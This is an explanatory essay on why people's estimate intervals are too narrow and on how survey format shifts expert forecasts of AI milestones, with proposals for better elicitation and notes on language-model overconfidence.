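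In one experiment, paying participants and asking them *frequency questions*, which ask how many of a set of intervals contain the right answer, together reduced measured overconfidence by about 65%. But frequency questions, like interval evaluation, lower stated confidence without widening the intervals.

One objection is that participants who are asked for 90% intervals should give them, since the experimenter has said exactly what she wants. One reply is that people answer from a habit that serves them well nearly everywhere else, and that experiments seldom give them much reason to break it. It's also hard to reward people for the right behaviour. Yaniv and Foster's students noticed that they could get a 95% hit rate by answering "zero to one billion" to 95% of the questions. This reply may show that people are being rational, but it doesn't help anyone who needs intervals that contain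 the right answer 90% of the time.

There is also evidence against the conversational account. According to Kaesler and colleagues, attempts to change why the listener wanted the estimate had no effect on overconfidence. Their own study gives the account some support, because people with a strong *need for closure*, a dislike of leaving questions open, gave narrower intervals. But the researchers note that such people may search for less information before answering. In the naive sampling model, searching less would mean a smaller sample and a narrower interval, so the finding fits both explanations.

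### Telling the explanations apart

Interval width should provide a clear test of the naive sampling model. Under the model, the judge who recalled countries of 10, 30, 50 and 90 million would give a 50% interval of 25 to 60 million and a 90% interval of 13 to 84 million, which is twice as wide. If people simply gave the range that seemed most useful, the two would be about equally wide. In the 2003 experiment, intervals did widen as the requested confidence rose, contrary to what Teigen and Jørgensen found. This may be because each student worked through all three confidence levels in separate blocks, so the change in level was hard to miss. A person who sees only one level has less reason to pay attention to it. If so, people can use information about the spread of the cases they remember, as the model requires, but don't always do so.

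Asking for the two ends separately raised the hit rate in Soll and Klayman's experiment, which is harder to explain with the sampling model. In the model, this change should make almost no difference, because each end is still a fractile of a small sample and lies too far in by the same amount on average, even if the judge recalls new cases for each end. Explaining the improvement requires a further assumption, for instance that the question about the upper end brings large countries to mind. The informativeness account explains it more easily, because moving a single number further out doesn't make it less specific. Teigen and Jørgensen likewise suggest asking separate "more than" and "less than" questions to get wider intervals.

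*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) proposes a newer theory in which people also rely on small samples, but of possible answers they generate rather than actual cases they recall. The more probable an answer is given what they know, the more often it comes to mind. This lets the theory cover questions for which there may be no similar cases to recall, such as how many dots just flashed on a screen or how many years someone expects to live. The samples are *autocorrelated*, which means that each tends to resemble the one before. A judge who starts from an arbitrary number may therefore stay too close to it, which is how the theory explains anchoring.

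For intervals, the theory works almost exactly like the naive sampling model. A judge with five samples would put them in order and use the second and fourth as the ends of a 60% interval. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people don't correct for the narrowness because the right correction depends on the shape of the distribution, which they don't know. Every version of the theory that they simulated reproduced the format effect, including one without autocorrelation. The effect is therefore evidence for small-sample theories in general, not for the features new to this one. Castillo, Li and Sanborn (2026), in *The samplr package*, have since released software for comparing such models with individual participants' answers.

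Asking people to judge their own 100% intervals immediately and again a week later could help show whether the intervals are too narrow because people rely on a few samples or because they want to be informative. Zhu and colleagues assume that people reuse the samples from a choice between two answers when they make the estimate that follows, to explain why the choice affects the estimate. If people also reused their samples when they judged a 100% interval they had just produced, all of the samples would lie inside it and they would give it a probability of 100%. After a week they would presumably have to generate new samples, and the probability should drop to somewhere near the hit rate. If people instead give narrow intervals to be informative, they never believed that the interval was certain to contain the answer, and should give it a much lower probability both times. The test wouldn't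 work with 90% intervals, because with only a few samples the smallest and largest fall outside the interval, so both explanations predict a low probability from the start.

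## How should people be asked when AI milestones will arrive?

Survey researchers can ask when AI will reach a milestone in two ways. In a *fixed-years* question, they give a year and ask for a probability, as in "How likely is it by 2030?" This format resembles the true-or-false statement about Burma's population. In a *fixed-probabilities* question, they give a probability and ask for the year, which is a fractile, as in "By what year is it 90% likely?" Someone who names a 10% year and a 90% year has produced the two ends of an 80% interval separately.

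Recent forecasts have been published both as years and as probabilities. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Its median expert named 2050 for AI that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens this century. In November the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, gave a 35% to 65% chance in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Readers can't tell from the form of a published number which question the forecaster answered, because anyone with a full probability curve over arrival dates can read off either a year or a probability.

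### The same milestone in two formats

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI provides the best evidence on whether the format matters. In autumn 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues took the survey. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*) gave a random half of them fixed-years questions and the other half fixed-probabilities questions. Each person kept the same format throughout, to avoid confusion.

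One milestone was *high-level machine intelligence*, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers:

| Probability supplied | Median answer | Years supplied | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years | 10% |
| 50% | 20 years | 20 years | 30% |
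| 90% | 50 years | 40 years | 50% |

The forecasts themselves are out of date. AI Impacts published the next edition's results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. But the difference between the formats is still informative, because respondents were randomly assigned to them and the two groups should have held much the same beliefs. Respondents who named years put a 50% chance at 20 years, while those who named probabilities gave only 30% at 20 years and didn't reach 50% until 40.

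Grace and colleagues also fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The 50% point was 34 years with fixed-years questions and 17 with the other format, again a factor of two. Fixed-years questions also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 editions. The researchers don't know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally to get their headline date of 2047.

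Factors other than the format also affect the answers. Grace and colleagues asked other participants when every *occupation* would be fully automatable, which sounds like nearly the same milestone, and the combined 50% date was 2116. That is about 70 years later than the date from the question about tasks, a much larger gap than the one between formats. The gap may have several causes, since the participants asked about occupations first answered questions about particular jobs, and only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Researchers also disagreed widely with each other. When they named the year by which high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years away.

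### Do overly narrow intervals explain the gap?

Overprecision, the tendency to produce intervals that are too narrow, doesn't explain why researchers give earlier dates when asked to name years. Narrowing an interval pulls its two ends towards the middle and leaves the middle where it was. Suppose researchers really believe their fixed-years answers, a 10% chance within 10 years and a 50% chance within 40. If naming years halved the spread on a logarithmic scale, the 50% answer would still be 40 years, and the 10% answer would move from 10 years to 20. The actual 50% answer was 20 years and the actual 10% answer was 5, so the middle moved, and the early end moved earlier instead of later.

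In both formats, the 50% date is four times as far away as the 10% date, but both dates are half as far away in the fixed-probabilities format. The fixed-probabilities dates are also closer together in years (15 years apart instead of 30). If the answers had only narrowed around a fixed middle, however, the 10% date would have been later, and it is earlier. Overprecision therefore can't explain the shift over this range.

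This test has three weaknesses. The figures are medians from separate groups, and the person in the middle on the 10% question may not be in the middle on the 50% question, so we can't conclude that a typical researcher's own two dates differ by a factor of four. People also like round numbers such as 5, 10, 20 and 50, which may make the doubling look neater than it is. The test also covers only the lower half of the curve, because the fixed-years questions about this milestone stopped at 40 years.

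Adamczewski's figures for another milestone, the automation of retail sales jobs, include dates for a 90% chance. The median fixed-years answer gave a 90% chance by 2073, and more than 85% of the people who named years put their 90% date earlier than that. Overprecision would make these upper dates earlier, so it may add to the general shift there. But the 50% dates shifted here too. The median fixed-years answer gave a 50% chance by 2043, and about 85% of the people who named years chose 2043 or earlier.

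A survey about a different milestone produced the pattern that overprecision does predict. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports when AI researchers and members of the public expect AI systems to have subjective experience. These are the average probabilities for the AI researchers, taken from curves fitted to their answers:

| By the year | Fixed years | Fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
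| 2025 | 18% | 4% |
| 2030 | 30% | 15% |
| 2040 | 43% | 38% |
| 2050 | 49% | 52% |
| 2060 | 54% | 60% |

The two curves cross at about 50%, and the curve from people who named years is steeper. The public's answers show the same crossing. Part of the difference may be specific to this topic, though. Someone who thinks there is an 18% chance that AI *already* has experiences can easily say so when given a year and asked for a probability. If she is instead given a probability of 10% and asked for a year, she has to name one in the past, which may not occur to her.

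So one survey shows a shift and the other a difference in spread, and no single correction would turn fixed-probabilities answers into fixed-years answers in both. Anchoring could explain a shift. People who name years may start from today and move outward too little, which would make all their dates too early. Or people who see "10, 20 and 40 years" may assume their probabilities should rise over that period, which could make their dates too late. Researchers could test the second idea by offering some participants 5, 10 and 20 years instead. If the supplied years affect people's answers, those participants should give higher probabilities for 10 and 20 years than participants who see the original list.

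### Checking forecasts against what happened

Comparing the answers with events should show which format is better, but the published scoring so far compares groups of forecasters. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and AI experts less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The underestimates give some support to fixed-probabilities questions, which produced earlier dates in the 2023 survey. But any format that produces earlier dates will look good after a period of surprisingly fast progress, even if people's intervals are much too narrow.

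Scoring the speed of progress doesn't test calibration either. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on their quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Neither figure measures how often their 80% intervals contain the truth.

High-level machine intelligence will arrive at most once, and a single outcome can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Pooling forecasts of different milestones helps less than it seems to. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, from folding laundry to writing songs, but one advance in general-purpose models could bring many of them within reach at once. If most arrive earlier than forecast, that may reflect a single surprise rather than dozens of independent errors.

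Scoring only the milestones that have been reached is also misleading. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 milestones a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. About ten will have arrived by then, all well before the dates at which she gave them even odds. Someone who looked only at those ten would conclude that she expected milestones far too late, so the other 90 have to count as well. Fixed-years questions make this easy, because every question about 2029 has a yes-or-no answer when the year ends. With fixed-probabilities questions, each person names different years, and some of those years are decades away.

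Somebody must also be able to tell whether the milestone has been reached. Grace and colleagues asked when tasks would be *feasible*, meaning that a leading lab could manage them within a year if it chose to, so a scorer would have to judge what labs could have done. People's later opinions could decide the outcome instead, but this can confuse readers about what the forecasts mean. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of its long-running expert panel, had to be corrected for an error about a question framed this way.

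### Spreading 100% over every outcome

A questioner can divide all the possible answers into bins and have people spread 100% across them, instead of picking a few years or probabilities to ask about. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) calls this method SPIES, for "subjective probability interval estimates". To get a 90% interval, a program starts with the most probable bin and adds neighbouring bins, including part of the last one if necessary, until the total is 90%.

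In their first experiment, 103 people in Pittsburgh predicted the high temperature a month ahead. The SPIES intervals contained the true temperature 88% of the time. Ordinary 90% intervals and intervals made from separate 5% and 95% fractiles each contained it 74% of the time. The fractile result is relevant here because people answering fixed-probabilities questions also give separate fractiles. But the true temperatures all fell between 67°F and 73°F, so it was almost as if all 103 people had answered the same question.

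The third experiment is a better test. Haran and colleagues asked 334 people when each of 16 American presidents was first elected, and told everyone that the answers lay between 1900 and 1999. SPIES intervals contained the right year 77% of the time, well above the 54% for ordinary intervals but still short of 90%. They were also twice as wide. People who used SPIES first later gave wider ordinary intervals, 21 years instead of 16. The adaptive procedure ADINA had no such lasting effect.

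For an AI milestone, the bins could look like this, with one forecaster's answers filled in:

| Milestone arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 to 2030 | 20% | 30% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 25% | 55% |
| 2036 to 2050 | 20% | 75% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 10% | 85% |
| After 2100 or never | 15% | 100% |

The running total gives the answer to any fixed-years question about the end of a bin, such as the 30% chance by the end of 2030. To reach 50%, we need another 20 points from the 25 in the third bin. If her probability is spread evenly within that bin, her 50% date is four-fifths of the way through it, at the end of 2034.

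She has no 90% date this century, and perhaps none at all, but in a fixed-probabilities survey she would have to invent one. In the 2023 survey, the *average* answer for the 90% date of high-level machine intelligence was about 457,000 years, presumably because a few people typed an enormous number to mean "never". Such answers barely affect the median, but the people who gave them had no good way to say what they meant, which the "later or never" bin provides.

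Leaving out the "later or never" bin also changes the other dates. If we ask the same forecaster to assume that the milestone arrives this century, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's result, only 85 points remain and the halfway mark is at 42.5. Her 50% date moves earlier, to mid-2033, although her beliefs haven't changed. The more probability she gives to "later or never", the larger the shift.

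The choice of bins can also affect people's answers. In their second experiment, Haran and colleagues varied the range of temperatures and the number of bins. With bins of 10 degrees, doubling the range left the intervals about 33 degrees wide. Narrower bins, however, led to narrower intervals. People who saw twenty bins instead of ten gave some probability to more of them (6.4 on average, against 4.2), but not to enough of them to make up for the bins being narrower. A list of single years would therefore probably produce narrower forecasts than a list of decades. People may also take the first and last bins as a hint about where the questioner expects the answer to be.

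All of this evidence comes from quantities that certainly have a value, such as tomorrow's high temperature, whereas an AI milestone may never arrive. Haran and colleagues hadn't tested SPIES on forecasts of whether an event will happen, so its success with temperatures and election years is only indirect evidence that it would improve AI timelines.

### Letting people rate their own range

The *four-step method* uses a single range. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) describes the steps, which several studies of expert judgment have used. The expert gives the lowest realistic value, then the highest, then a best estimate, and finally the probability that the truth lies between the first two numbers. She therefore evaluates her own range instead of having to produce one that matches a set probability such as 90%, and people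 are much less overconfident when they evaluate ranges than when they produce them.

Suppose a forecaster says that a milestone is realistically 4 to 16 years away and that she is 60% sure of this range. Someone who needs an 80% interval can widen it. If her beliefs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 80% interval runs from about 3 to 23 years. This result depends on the assumed shape and on her 60% being accurate. People usually still overestimate the chance that their own ranges contain the answer, even when asked to judge it, so 23 years may be too early for the upper end.

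The method puts the best estimate after the range in the hope that people will consider extreme possibilities before they settle on a number. Mandel and colleagues tested this by asking some people for the best estimate first. The order had no effect on calibration and hardly any on accuracy, so a survey can use whichever order is easier to follow. However, their confidence scale ran only from 50% to 100%. People sometimes assign a probability of 50% or less even to their own 90% intervals, so a timeline survey should offer the full scale from 0% to 100%. It also needs a separate question about whether the milestone will ever arrive, since "never" can't be the end of a range.

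Asking for a lower level of confidence might help too. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Budescu and Du in which 90% intervals were too narrow, 70% intervals were about right and 50% intervals were too wide. But the 50% intervals in Alpert and Raiffa's study were much too narrow, so no level always works.

### Asking language models instead

Language models also give intervals that are too narrow. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked small models of the time for rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and 65% of their 99% intervals contained the answer. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on population statistics. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, and more reasoning didn't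 reliably help. Changing the format has had mixed results. When Epstein and colleagues used the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini assigned to possible answers, instead of asking it for a 99% interval, the hit rate rose from 64% to 90%. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found that models were less confident in an answer, and better calibrated, when it appeared to come from the user. That resembles the advantage of judging someone else's interval, but the questions were multiple-choice. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) found that asking models to attach weights to several estimates raised three measures of error by two to four percentage points, so a format like SPIES may not help them. Hobor and colleagues got close to 95% by widening each model's intervals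 according to its errors on similar questions, but that requires many similar questions with known answers, which don't exist for something like high-level machine intelligence.

### Choosing the questions

If a decision depends on a particular date, it is simplest to ask about that date. A government that wants to know whether a law expiring in 2030 will be in force when a milestone arrives needs the probability that the milestone arrives by 2030, and it shouldn't have to infer this from a median year. When the forecasts will serve many purposes, bins that cover every outcome are more flexible, because readers can work out both probabilities and dates from them. Nobody has shown that asking for probabilities makes AI timelines more accurate, so the case for it is mainly practical. Respondents can allow for the milestone never arriving, the answers can't produce an average of 457,000 years,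 and each forecast can be checked on a known date.

Because the supplied years or bins may influence the answers, researchers should randomly assign respondents to different versions of the question and publish the results separately. Averaging two formats hides the disagreement between them. Reporting "even odds in 17 or 34 years, depending on how we ask" instead of "2047" shows readers how firm the estimate is. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace, who leads the survey, recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

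Researchers could also show each person what her answers imply in the other format. The forecaster with the bins would read that her answers imply a 50% chance by the end of 2034 and no 90% date this century, and could then revise them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the Forecasting Research Institute can track how individuals change their minds because it questions the same panel repeatedly. Researchers could ask a panel like this for probabilities in one round and years in the next. Half of the panel should start with each format, since some beliefs would change between rounds. This would show whether individuals contradict themselves, which the 2023 survey couldn't do because each person saw only one format.
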